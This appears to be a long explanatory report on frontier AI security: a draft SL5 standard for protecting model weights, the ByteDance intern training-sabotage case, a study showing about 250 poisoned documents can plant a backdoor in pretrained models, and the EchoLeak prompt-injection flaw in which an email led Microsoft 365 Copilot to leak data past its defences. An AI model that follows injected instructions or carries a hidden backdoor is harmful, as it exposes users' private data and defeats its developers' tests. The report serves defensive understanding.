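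Enclaves would run only software that the laboratory had tested and cryptographically signed, so nobody could try out new code there. Applying this rule everywhere would make research very slow, so the task force allows more freedom in the wider network. Suppose Heron's successor designs an experiment. The model runs inside the enclave, and its plan passes to the wider network, where a confined machine with no access to the weights runs the untested code.

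Each enclave would also have a cap on outgoing data, like those at some high-security sites today. Hardware would enforce the cap, so even an undetected intruder who controlled the software could not send data faster. The task force lists the size of the cap as an open question. If the weights take up two terabytes and the developer wants stealing them to take at least a year, it can allow an average of about half a megabit per second. That would still carry some 10,000 words of plain text every second, more than enough for a research team to read its model's answers.

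Other research data could quickly use up the connection's capacity. The task force suggests analysing results inside the enclave and sending out only summaries, or removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers. It acknowledges that the approach depends on the weights being much larger than the output people need. RAND's experts disagreed about such caps in 2024. Some considered them extremely useful and easy to work with, while others expected them to fail to stop thieves and to severely harm legitimate work.

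The cap would most restrict training runs spread over several sites. Each enclave has to be at a single site, and no network may connect one enclave directly to another. Machines that train one model together must keep exchanging updates, and at half a megabit per second, one two-terabyte update would take about a year. Anything too large for the cap has to travel on encrypted disks. The task force speculates that some reinforcement learning could work with one exchange of disks a day. A developer who couldn't train that way would have to fit the run into one site, where the available electricity would limit its size.

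The task force might change this rule if someone could show that long-distance links are safe from a capable state. For links between sites in the wider network, it requires two encryption devices in a row from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic. It asks whether even this would be enough for enclaves. That question became more pressing in December 2026, when the US National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies were a significant threat to cryptographic systems. The details are secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether the discoveries affect devices of this kind.

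### Buildings and chips

Every machine and workplace on the SL5 network would be in what the task force calls a Red Zone, a space enclosed by continuous walls, floor and ceiling like a room for classified work. Staff would enter through interlocking double doors and leave phones outside, since the draft bans wireless devices, cameras and microphones. Racks in the weight enclaves would have shielding that weakens radio signals by 100 decibels, a ten-billion-fold reduction in power. The shielding would guard against spies with antennas and against the possibility that an advanced model could communicate secretly by varying its machine's emissions.

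The company's own security chief could certify that a site met these rules. The task force asks whether such a certificate would give meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. Self-certification wouldn't make the shielding less effective, but a customer or regulator would have only the company's word that it had been installed properly.

An AI chip also needs protection from its host, the server it works inside, because an intruder who controls the host may be able to read what the chip is processing. The task force wants a strict form of confidential computing, in which the chip itself blocks the host's access and runs only signed programs. Signed programs could still leak data if someone found a way to combine permitted operations, and the task force says current products lack a defence against this.

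Today's chips have other shortcomings. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, memory isolation depends on a protected area of the host's processor, and commercial threat models leave out physical attacks. Manufacturers build security features into the silicon, so buyers have to ask for them years ahead, while the design can still change. The task force does not know whether suitable chips will arrive in time.

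### Staff and suppliers

The draft sorts every job into one of five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for custodians of the weights. All staff would complete a disclosure form modelled on the US government's security clearance form. The company would repeat its checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest, and would interview candidates and their references for the top two levels. From SenL-3 upwards, staff would have to report foreign contacts and accept restrictions on second jobs. From SenL-4 they would also have to report travel, and at SenL-5 they would accept restrictions that continue after they leave.

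Operations on the weights would need approval from two people, at least one of them at SenL-5. Only SenL-5 staff could enter a Red Zone without an escort, and two authorised people would have to be there at all times. The escort rule seems unworkable if taken literally, because all access to the SL5 network is from Red Zones and a researcher at any lower tier would need a SenL-5 escort for the whole working day. The task force will presumably have to relax the rule or give SenL-5 clearance to far more people than the custodians it describes.

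A private company also can't investigate its staff the way a government can. The task force treats this as one of its three main open questions and suggests that laboratories may need classified contracts or new legal powers. AI laboratories employ many people who aren't US citizens, and the task force doesn't yet know how to apply equivalent checks to them. It also doesn't yet know how much monitoring is feasible under privacy laws in states such as California and Illinois.

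For hardware, the draft mostly follows existing NIST guidance on supply chains. Laboratories would rank their suppliers by importance, use more than one where possible, and use X-rays and electrical tests to check for tampering. The draft also takes the less familiar step of treating data as a supply that somebody may have tampered with. All outside data would stay in a physically separate staging area until it passed automated screening, and people would review at least a sample of whatever the screening flagged.

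A network without an outside connection still needs outside data, so staff can unwittingly carry in text that an attacker has poisoned. The task force admits that the best available screening is insufficient against sophisticated attackers and that a full solution needs a research breakthrough. Until then, it asks laboratories to record which version of a detector checked which data, so that they can rescreen old data when detectors improve.

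### Why a public service cannot work this way

One control in NIST's catalogue is to put publicly accessible components on a separate part of the network. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* marks this control "Not applicable" because the SL5 network has no such components. The draft covers deployment only within the laboratory, so Heron's insurer could not send Heron a question.

Opening a connection for customers would undo the other controls as well. Suppose Heron answered 100 million people a day with 500 words each. The answers would come to about 300 gigabytes of plain text a day, and a connection with that capacity could carry out two terabytes of weights in about a week. A cap on outgoing data that might delay a thief for a year in a research enclave would have to be about fifty times higher. Customers' questions are also outside data, and the draft requires screening of anything a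 model might read, including prompts. A detector that skilled attackers can already fool would have to screen every question before the customer got an answer, and people could review only a small fraction of the questions.

RAND recognised the problem in 2024 when it exempted production use from complete isolation. It proposed developing specialised devices that would store the weights and run the model without letting anyone copy the weights out. Banks protect cryptographic keys with similar devices, but a frontier model is far larger than a key and needs racks of chips. Until such devices exist for models, a public service can use parts of the SL5 design, such as signed software and tighter control of staff access, but it can't have the isolation that the rest of the design depends on.

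A developer could keep its strongest model in an enclave and sell weaker ones. This would make sense in the task force's main case, where most of the model's value comes from internal research. It would make less sense for a company that needs revenue from its best model to pay for the next one. Once such a company had released its best model, the enclave would protect only its successors.

### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

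On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. It cited two people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). The newspaper also quoted Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security. She said neither company was fully at SL3, a level she considered well below what they would need against a state such as China.

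Anthropic disputed how the report described the assessments and said RAND had carried them out without access to its internal systems. This is a reasonable objection to a precise rating, because many SL3 measures, such as who can open the weight storage and how well the monitoring works, are hard to judge from outside. Reuters could not independently verify the report, and OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to its requests for comment.

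The objection matters less to the main finding, because Anthropic had already conceded much of that finding. In a risk report in August, the company described sophisticated insiders and state attackers using chains of previously unknown software flaws as "out of scope" for its safeguards. According to Faisal, it added that no frontier developer met that bar and that it was investing heavily to get there. *Closing the AI Security Gap* also puts the frontier companies at roughly SL3. The remaining dispute is mostly about whether the companies have reached SL3 or just missed it. Nobody in these accounts argues that either company is at SL4.

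Just missing SL3 still matters, because SL3 is the first level that should stop a disloyal employee. A single rating for a whole company may also hide differences between its systems. RAND defines its levels for systems, and treats training, research, internal use, service to the public and installation at a customer's site as separate environments. A laboratory might guard an unreleased model at SL3 and keep an older one on a server that would rate lower.

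### The price in research speed

Rosen told the Financial Times that better protection would require the companies to isolate systems from outside networks, tighten control of their suppliers and restrict employees' access. She acknowledged that this could slow the development of new models (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thought the laboratories could do much more and should "frankly be required to".

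Nobody knows how large the slowdown would be. RAND's experts differed widely over the cost of the stricter measures, and those that would hurt productivity and collaboration were the most controversial. If, as a hypothetical example, strict security reduced a laboratory's research speed by a tenth, after a year the laboratory would be about five weeks behind where it could have been. A rival that stole its methods might save many months. On these numbers, security would be worthwhile even for a laboratory that cared only about staying ahead, provided that theft was likely and the measures worked.

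But the laboratory would certainly lose the five weeks, while the theft might never happen. Competitors that spent less on security would also gain from its delay. This is the best argument for Neuberger's position, because a legal requirement would slow all the companies it covered, and none of them would fall behind the others by complying. It would not slow laboratories abroad, so a company worried about them would still have reason to resist.

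The task force proposes that laboratories prepare early and accept the full restrictions later. A laboratory can design a shielded building or negotiate with a chip maker while its researchers carry on as before. It would close the network only when its models were valuable enough to justify the loss of speed. However, the buildings and special hardware cost money even if the laboratory never uses them for this purpose. The plan also relies on the laboratory recognising about six months in advance that it will need the restrictions, and commercial pressure at that point would favour waiting.

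Governments could reduce some of these costs. According to Mehta, Rosen wants US agencies to give the companies classified threat assessments and specialist help. The task force cites the stronger encryption devices that the National Security Agency certifies for government and its contractors, and a government programme for trusted chip suppliers that private companies can use only when working on a government contract.

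## Sabotage of training: ByteDance and the 250-document experiment

An isolated network and a cap on outgoing data do little against someone who wants to spoil a model instead of copying it. The saboteur may be an employee authorized to use the cluster, or a stranger whose web page the staff collected for training. Either one attacks the model's integrity, which means that its data, code and weights are what the developer believes them to be. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* has laboratories follow different rules for classified rooms depending on whether they are worried only about theft or also about sabotage.

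### The intern at ByteDance

In October 2024, posts on Chinese social media alleged that an intern at ByteDance, TikTok's owner, had disrupted training on more than 8,000 advanced chips and caused losses of tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance confirmed that an intern had maliciously interfered with model training for a research project in its commercialisation technology team, and that it had dismissed him in August. According to the South China Morning Post, ByteDance said this had not affected its official commercial projects, online operations or large language models. TechNode (2024) reported that the company called the figures for chips and losses exaggerated.

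The company gave its staff more detail in a notice on 5 November, which 凤凰网科技, the technology desk of the Chinese news site ifeng, describes in *被字节开除的实习生、北大博士田柯宇，在世界模型领域创业* (2026). The notice said that the intern, Tian Keyu, was unhappy with how his team shared its resources, and that in June and July 2024 he had written and altered code to attack the project's training runs. Later that month a Beijing court accepted ByteDance's lawsuit against him. The company wanted 8 million yuan in damages (about $1.1 million), far less than the losses first rumoured, as well as 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. Chinese companies often sue employees, but The Star's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024) called a claim of this size against an intern unusual.

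The court awarded ByteDance 500,000 yuan, about $69,000 at the same exchange rate, for breach of contract. It rejected the company's claim for 8 million yuan and its demand for an apology. ByteDance appealed, and the appeal was still pending in mid-October 2026, according to 凤凰网科技's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026). Bloomberg, which saw the judgment, reported that the court also ordered Tian to forfeit his wages, according to 凤凰网科技's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026). Tian said the 500,000 yuan equaled his three years of wages plus some legal costs, so it isn't clear whether the forfeited wages are part of the award or additional to it.

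On a podcast in October 2026, Tian admitted interfering with another intern's program and said that it was wrong. He said he did it because the intern had been taking colleagues' computing resources and stopping their jobs, and complaints to the team's leader had not solved the problem. He denied being short of chips himself. He also objected to the word "poisoning", which the Chinese press uses for the case, according to 字母榜's *田柯宇“投毒”疑云* (2026). He has a point, since the public accusations concern altered code and not planted training data.

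After the podcast, a document by people who had worked on the affected projects began to circulate. Three of them put their names to it, and 凤凰网科技 found public records that supported their connection with ByteDance. Neither the company nor Tian had responded to the document's new allegations when the article appeared. The three accounts differ a good deal:

| | ByteDance's notice | Tian | Colleagues' document |
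|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | June and July 2024 | About five times in some ten days | Up to four months |
| Target | Training runs of a research project | One intern's program | A research project using at most 100 chips, then Goku, a much larger video generation project |
| Method | Writing and altering code | A program, written with GPT's help, that stopped or stalled the job | Altered library code on a shared machine, and many files apparently meant to disrupt training |

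According to the colleagues, the damage was mostly wasted time. From May to July, Goku's training runs kept failing in ways that were hard to reproduce. When many chips train one model and only a few machines behave oddly, the cause could be the hardware, the data, the settings or the code. The team read logs, repeated jobs and moved them to other machines. If a run then recovered, nobody could be sure the last change had fixed it.

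The team found the cause by chance. On 30 July, while looking into another failure, a member noticed odd changes in the software that feeds data to the model on one machine. According to the document, login records showed that only Tian and the machine's owner had used it. The next day the team found the suspicious files in Tian's personal directory.

### Controls that might have helped

Separation of duties means dividing authority so that no single person can carry out a sensitive action alone. ByteDance's team seems to have had little such separation. Tian said that the intern he opposed held administrator rights, and Tian could interfere with that intern's running program. If he is right, at least two interns could stop other people's work. The software that allocates chips could have enforced a quota for each person and let people stop only their own jobs. Those limits would have made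 the interference harder and removed the grievance that Tian gives as his reason. Vetting might not have helped much, because a background check won't reveal a motive that arises from a quarrel at work.

Code review is a limited defence here because reviewers normally read changes submitted to a project's shared code. The altered code was reportedly in a copy of a standard library already installed on one machine, so no reviewer would have had a reason to open it. To catch such a change, the cluster has to compare the software on each machine with a fingerprint of the approved version before a job starts. The SL5 draft's rule about signed code would require this check inside a weight enclave.

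Checking the logs narrowed the search to one person in about a day, after the team had spent months treating the failures as a technical problem. According to the document, Tian also took part in the team's debugging meetings. If so, the team was discussing its suspicions in front of the person it later accused, which is a good reason to have an outsider investigate faults that stay unexplained for weeks. Logs also have to be stored where the people whose activity they record can't edit them.

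A reproducible run is one that someone else can repeat from the same code, data, settings and starting point. If a run fails on one machine and succeeds on an identical one, the first machine is worth inspecting. Repeating a whole large run would cost too much, and an exact match is often unrealistic because chips that add numbers in a slightly different order get slightly different results. A team can still replay a short stretch from a saved checkpoint and check whether the errors follow roughly the same path.

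These controls are suited to sabotage that makes training fail. Everyone on Goku knew something was wrong, even if they didn't know what. A saboteur who let training run normally and changed only what the model learned would be much harder to notice, and wouldn't necessarily need an account on the cluster.

### Two hundred and fifty documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested how much planted text such an attack would need. The researchers came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They studied backdoors, hidden behaviours that a model shows only when its input contains a specific trigger, such as a phrase.

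Earlier work had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, for instance 0.1%. This reassured developers of large models, because larger models train on more data and an attacker would need to supply more of it to reach that percentage. But larger models also learn more from each example. Souly and colleagues wanted to know which effect is stronger.

The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. They trained each model on about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common ratio for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smallest models on half and double that amount, to vary the amount of data while keeping model size fixed. For each set-up, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data, and they ran each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

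The researchers designed a harmless backdoor, meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger and write normally otherwise. They measured its effect by perplexity, a score for how unpredictable a text is. An increase of more than 50 after the trigger meant the text was noticeably broken. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size.

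The share of the training data is easy to work out. A poisoned document averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens, or about 315,000 words, which is the length of a few novels. Dividing by the amount of text each model read gives:

| Weights in the model | Training tokens | Poisoned share | One poisoned token in about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 29,000 |
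| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 95,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 333,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 619,000 |

The poisoned share of the training data fell by a factor of more than 20 from the smallest model to the largest, but the attack worked about equally well on both. If an attacker had to poison 0.1% of the data, as previously assumed, the largest model would have required roughly 155,000 documents of this length.

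Supplying the text seems to be the easy part of the attack. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by other researchers that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, or about 0.27% of one widely used public training set. That is more than a thousand times the share in the bottom row. The comparison is rough because the datasets differ and a developer may filter out the altered text.

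Further experiments suggest that the result isn't limited to gibberish. The team gave a half-trained public model with 6.9 billion weights a backdoor that made it switch from English to German. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the training data. The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the later training on chosen examples, where the backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference.

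### How far the result reaches

The largest model in the study is small by current standards, so the results don't establish what would happen in a model trained on many trillions of tokens. The number of documents needed to plant a backdoor stayed constant over a twentyfold range of training data, which is good evidence within that range and a reason for concern beyond it. The study also tested only simple behaviours. Souly and colleagues leave open whether a more complicated backdoor, such as one that makes an agent act maliciously in one particular situation, would need more examples.

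The biggest gap is that the study did not test whether a backdoor survives the training that follows pretraining. Heron's developer would refine the base model, which might weaken or remove the backdoor, so the study does not demonstrate a complete attack on a finished assistant. Earlier evidence is mixed. One study found that gibberish backdoors survived later training, but its models had at most 7 billion weights, and the large ones were trained on relatively little text. Another found that backdoors were more likely to persist in larger models, but those backdoors had not been planted during pretraining.

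When the team kept training the 6.9-billion-weight model on clean text, the language-switching backdoor slowly became less reliable. The speed of this decline depended on how the poisoned examples had been mixed into the data, but the researchers could not explain why from three cases. A developer therefore can't count on a fixed amount of clean training to remove a backdoor, especially one it doesn't know about.

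### Why a poisoned model can pass its tests

The harm at ByteDance appeared during training, but a backdoor can remain harmless and unnoticed until someone supplies the trigger, perhaps months after release. Souly and colleagues found that their fine-tuned models behaved normally on requests without the trigger and did about as well on standard benchmarks as models trained on clean data. The insurer could test Heron on a million real claims and get excellent results, because none would contain the trigger.

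Without some clue to the trigger, searching for it by trying every possible phrase is impractical. If the trigger is three words in a fixed order from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are a trillion possibilities, and testing a thousand a second would take about 32 years. Near misses may not help either, because the models mostly ignored phrases that resembled the real triggers when the researchers tried them. Cleverer search methods, or methods that examine the model's inner workings, might do better, and Souly and colleagues ask for more research on them.

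Good test results are therefore weak evidence in an assurance case that nobody tampered with a model's training. Better evidence has to come from the training environment, such as records of what went into the run and who could change it. An insurer that buys access to Heron can't collect these records itself and would have to rely on the developer or an outside auditor.

Because of the delay, returning to a clean checkpoint could also mean losing most of the training work. Poisoned documents scattered through the data shape the model from early on, so a checkpoint from before the backdoor took hold might come from very early in the run. If the developer learns the trigger, it can block the phrase in its own service as a stopgap, but people who have downloaded the weights would have to block it themselves.

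### Provenance and screening

Provenance is the record of where a piece of data came from, when the developer collected it and what anyone has done to it since. With good records and a fingerprint of each file, Heron's developer could detect changes made after collection, whether by an intruder or by staff. If a website turned out to have published poisoned pages, the developer could also find out which of its models were trained on those pages and exclude the pages from the next run.

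Provenance can't establish that the source was honest. A poisoned page may have a flawless record showing that the developer copied it from its real address on a known date and never altered it. Limiting the data to trusted sources would help, but it would exclude much of the web text that pretraining depends on, and the Wikipedia estimate suggests that well-regarded sources can be manipulated too.

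Screening looks at the content itself. Long stretches of gibberish are easy to find because they look unlike ordinary writing. The attack in the experiment might therefore do badly against a competent filter. Poisoned text that reads normally would be harder to catch. Souly and colleagues also mention research in which a model learned a hidden response that never appeared in its training data. In that case, a filter that looks for the bad behaviour would find nothing to remove.

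The amount of training data makes human review difficult. If every document in the largest model's training data were as long as the poisoned ones, there would be about 155 million of them. Reading a random 1% at one document a minute would take one person about 13 working years, and the sample would contain two or three of the 250 poisoned documents. An automatic detector does better, but one that wrongly flagged only one clean document in a thousand would still send reviewers about 155,000 clean documents, along with any poisoned ones it caught.

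A filter doesn't have to be perfect, though. In the experiment 250 documents were enough and 100 were not, so a filter that removed 150 of the 250 would have defeated the attack. An attacker who expects a filter can plant more documents, but the defender has the advantage of moving second. As Souly and colleagues point out, the attacker has to commit to the poisoned text first, and the developer can then inspect both the data and the trained model with whatever methods exist by then.

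A capable attacker might combine poisoned text with tampered software, which the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* warns could make an attack more damaging. For instance, an accomplice inside the developer might switch off the filter for one batch of documents. The checks on staff and code that ByteDance's team lacked would then matter as much as the filter. Poisoning the fine-tuning data may be more direct, because developers often get that data from outside contractors, and an attacker could try to get hired by one. Researchers have studied the feasibility of this approach less than the poisoning of web pages.

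## EchoLeak: a deployed assistant that could leak data

Planted text can also do harm after training, when a deployed model reads it. Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions using their company's mail, files and chats. More than 10,000 businesses had adopted it by mid-2024, according to the academic case study *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025). In June 2025 the start-up Aim Security disclosed that an outsider could have made Copilot leak this material by sending an employee one email. Aim named the flaw EchoLeak, and it is listed in the public register of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-32711.

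### What Aim found and how Microsoft fixed it

Aim co-founder Adir Gruss told Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, that the company's researchers had spent about three months working out how Copilot operated. They wanted to know whether AI agents had an equivalent of the "zero-click" flaws in mobile phones, which let an attacker in without any mistake by the owner.

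When an employee asks Copilot a question, it searches the company's material and passes whatever looks relevant to a language model. That can include an email from a stranger. In Aim's demonstration, the model followed instructions in such an email. It picked out sensitive information from the other material and wrote its answer in a form that made the employee's software send that information to the attacker. The employee did not have to open the email, click on anything or approve anything.

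The victim still had to use Copilot. Goldman describes the assistant as scanning mail in the background, but Reddy and Gujral, and Ravia (2025) in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, give more technical accounts in which it retrieved the email in response to a question. The difference is small for someone who uses Copilot every day.

Microsoft had given Copilot three defenses against attacks of this kind: a classifier to catch injected instructions, a filter to remove outside links from answers, and a rule limiting the addresses its web page could contact. Ravia and his colleagues at Aim got past all three. They could also keep Copilot from citing the email as a source, so a victim would have had little reason to suspect it.

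The attacker could obtain anything Copilot had loaded for that conversation. According to Ravia, this could include the chat history, the names of the user and the organisation, and whatever Copilot had fetched from the mailbox, stored files, internal sites and Teams messages. Copilot could read what the employee could read, so an attack on a finance director would probably have exposed more than an attack on a trainee.

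Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10, which counts as critical, while NIST rated it 7.5, or high. According to GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, both judged that the attack was easy, needed no account or user action, and could expose a great deal of confidential data. Microsoft scored the flaw higher because it also judged that the damage could spread beyond the faulty component and slightly affect data integrity.

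Aim reported the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft tried a fix in April, found further problems in May, and then completed the repair on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Aim published its findings only after the repair. Gruss told Goldman that five months was very long for a flaw like this. He attributed part of the delay to the flaw's novelty, which meant it took time to find the right teams at Microsoft and explain the problem to them.

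Microsoft said the flaw had affected no customers, and Aim knew of none. Three days after the disclosure, the US cybersecurity agency also recorded no exploitation. Outsiders can't check this well, because Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers and a successful attack would have left the victim with nothing obvious to report. Still, nobody has produced evidence that anyone except the researchers used EchoLeak.

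Sources disagree about how new EchoLeak was. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case in which prompt injection produced a concrete data leak from an AI system in commercial use. But on the day of the disclosure, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) described it as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Ravia makes a narrower claim that is easier to defend, which is that earlier attacks needed the user to point the assistant at a malicious page or could extract only limited kinds of data, while EchoLeak had neither restriction.

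### Instructions and data in the same stream

SQL injection is an older security problem similar to this one. Many websites build database commands that include text from visitors, and for years attackers typed commands into form fields and got the database to run them. The attack is named after SQL, the language of those commands. Programmers can now reliably prevent it by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database treats the text only as data.

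Language models have no equivalent, as David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explained in December 2025 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A model receives one sequence of tokens, the pieces into which software divides text, and predicts the next one. The developer's rules, the user's question and a stranger's email are all part of that sequence. Labels can mark where the email begins and ends, but they are also tokens, and nothing in the model forces it to treat the text between them differently.

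In David C's example, a recruiter asks a model to score job applications, and an applicant hides a sentence in their CV telling the model to approve it. The recruiter sees the CV as material to assess, but the model may act on the hidden sentence as if the recruiter had written it.

He suggests thinking of the model as a "confused deputy", an old security term for a program that can end up using its authority on behalf of someone who has less. In EchoLeak, the attacker had no access to the company's files, but Copilot did. Ravia calls this a "scope violation" because an email from outside the company could direct the model to information inside it.

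### Why better training security would not have helped

Copilot used OpenAI's GPT-4 at the time, according to Ravia. Suppose OpenAI had trained GPT-4 in a sealed building, on chips with verified firmware, with two people approving every use of the weights, and no one had poisoned the training data. Microsoft would then have received exactly the model OpenAI meant to build, but the email attack would still have worked.

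The attacker did not need to copy or change the model's weights. The model followed instructions in text, as its developer had trained it to do, and Ravia points out that its skill at this also made it good at following an attacker's complicated instructions. Restoring an earlier checkpoint would not have removed the weakness. The stolen information was customers' mail and files, which were never in the training environment.

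Data poisoning, by contrast, changes the model's weights. The NCSC classifies it separately from manipulating a model's input, according to Digital Watch's *UK NCSC publishes framework on adversarial attacks against AI systems*.

Training does matter in another way, because a developer can choose to teach a model to ignore instructions in outside content. But a developer could do this just as well on a badly protected cluster, so Heron's insurer learns little about its exposure to an attack like EchoLeak from an excellent audit of the cluster where Heron was made.

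### Controls on the assistant, and what they cost

Willison attributes leaks like this to a combination he calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to text from an attacker, and a way to send data out. Removing any one of them stops the leak, but all three are useful. A claims assistant, for example, needs to read claims files, read claimants' letters and communicate with people to do its job.

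Narrow permissions limit the private data an assistant can reach. David C recommends a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model should have only a person's privileges while it is processing material from that person. Under this rule, Heron could read a claimant's letter but would lose access to every file the claimant could not see, so an attacker's letter could expose almost nothing. However, a claims handler often wants Heron to compare a letter with the insurer's internal notes, which the rule would forbid. The handler would have to compare them without Heron, or the insurer would have to accept a looser rule, such as access to the notes on that one claim.

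Another approach is to separate untrusted content. The simplest way is to label outside text and tell the model not to obey it, which barely affects the user but depends on the model complying. A stricter system keeps outside mail away from internal documents. Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft introduced options to stop Copilot from using external communications in some contexts, and acknowledge that Copilot might then miss relevant information. For example, if a customer's email contained the only record of a changed delivery date, the assistant would give the old date.

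Filters can check what goes into the model or what comes out. Input filters have to recognise an attack, but Aim's email looked like a message to a human employee. David C warns against relying on lists of forbidden phrases because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. A stricter filter catches more attacks but also blocks more innocent mail. If an insurer received 20,000 emails a day and its filter wrongly blocked one in 200, staff would have 100 blocked emails to sort through every day.

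Filtering outputs is easier than filtering inputs, since there are fewer ways to get data out than ways to phrase an instruction. The safest output filter removes all links and outside content from answers, but users then can't click through to a supplier's website or see a picture in an answer. Microsoft instead allowed a list of approved addresses, and one of the approved services could pass data on to an address that was not on the list.

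Confirmation requires a person to approve an action before the assistant carries it out. This is a good control for payments, deletions and outgoing mail, but it would probably have done nothing against EchoLeak. Reddy and Gujral note that Copilot couldn't send email on its own. The data left while the employee's software was displaying an answer, so there was no action for anyone to approve. Confirmation also takes up attention. A claims handler who deals with 50 letters a day and must approve two actions for each will see 100 requests, and may well start approving them unread.

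David C prefers safeguards outside the model, in ordinary software that applies the same rule regardless of what the model writes. If the software gives Heron no way to make payments, a letter cannot cause Heron to make one. He advises designers to assume that an attacker can use any tool the model can use, and to ask what the worst result would be.

Logs do not prevent the first leak, but operators can use them to spot an attack in preparation. Attackers usually have to refine their text, and David C suggests watching for failed attempts to use tools as an early sign. To investigate a leak, an operator may need the full text of the model's inputs and outputs and a list of the documents it retrieved. The list has to come from the surrounding software, because an attacker may be able to keep the model from naming its sources. These logs would contain the same medical records and private messages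 that the operator is trying to protect. Employees might also object to their employer keeping every question they ask.

A hosted service is easier to fix quickly than software on customers' machines, because the provider can change it for everyone at once. But customers depend entirely on the provider. Copilot's customers were exposed for about five months to a flaw they had not heard of, and as far as Ravia and his colleagues knew, no administrator's setting could have prevented the attack. A fix may also remove a feature that some customers were using.

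### How well current models resist

Developers now publish the results of prompt injection tests in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. The number of attempts is very important when interpreting these results, because an attacker can easily send another email. Anthropic has published some of the most detailed figures, and the table shows how they vary.

| Claude model | Test | Attempts | Success rate of attacks |
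|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Earlier benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan | 1 | 4.7% |
| | | 10 | 33.6% |
| | | 100 | 63% |
| Opus 4.6 | Limited coding environment | 200 | 0% without added safeguards |
| Opus 4.6 | Using a computer through its graphical interface | 1 | 17.8% without safeguards |
| | | 200 | 78.6% without, 57.1% with |
| Opus 4.8 | Coding, against an attacker that adapts | 1 | 7.03% without, 2.09% with |
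| Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's benchmark for indirect injection | 15 | 5.5% |
| Opus 5 | The same benchmark | 15 | 2.0% |

The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, which also reports that prompt injections succeeded against some competing models as often as 92% of the time. VentureBeat reported the February 2026 results for Opus 4.6 and later the coding results for Opus 4.8. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* is the source for the Opus 5 results and the comparison with its predecessor.

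If each attempt on Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7% chance of success, about 38% of attackers would succeed within ten attempts and more than 99% within a hundred. The measured rates were lower, at 33.6% and 63%, presumably because some situations were much harder to attack than others. Repeated attempts still raised the success rate well above the 4.7% for a single attempt.

Some published rates measure the proportion of all attacks that worked, not the chance that an attacker with many attempts would eventually succeed. In Anthropic's own browser tests of Opus 4.5, an adaptive attacker had 100 attempts in each environment, and improved safeguards reduced this proportion from 8.0% with the model alone to 1.4%. An insurer would want to know whether a few environments were easy to break into or many were broken into once or twice, but the 1.4% average is consistent with both.

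The most encouraging result of 2026 was a drop in reported successful attacks on models using browsers. Professional testers attacked Opus 4.8 in 129 web environments that Anthropic had kept out of its training, and VentureBeat's headline put the hijacking rate at 31% before safeguards engaged. For Opus 5, The Decoder reported no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. The comparison is imperfect because the Opus 5 result concerns Anthropic's own software, which normally includes safeguards, but this is still a large improvement in a short time.

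Even with no successful attacks in 129 scenarios, the true success rate could be as high as about 2.3% at the 95% confidence level if the scenarios were a random sample of everything an attacker might try, and attackers don't choose at random. A zero can also go out of date quickly, as the coding results show. Opus 4.6 withstood 200 attempts, but its successor, Opus 4.8, failed in 7.03% of single attempts before safeguards. Either the newer model was weaker in this respect or the attacks had become stronger, and the effect on a customer is much the same in both cases.

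Other developers also report progress. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. For the GPT-5.6 generation, TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported a low failure rate when attacks came directly through the chat, but a higher one when they came through tools and outside content, as EchoLeak did. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 described Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model yet on an external benchmark for indirect injection.

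The companies that sell the models released most of these results. Gray Swan provides some outside scrutiny and has run a large public competition in which people tried to attack AI agents through external content. Staff of OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and the US and UK governments' AI testing bodies helped write the report on the competition (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). The developers are thus involved in much of the research, though an open competition draws on attackers they did not choose.

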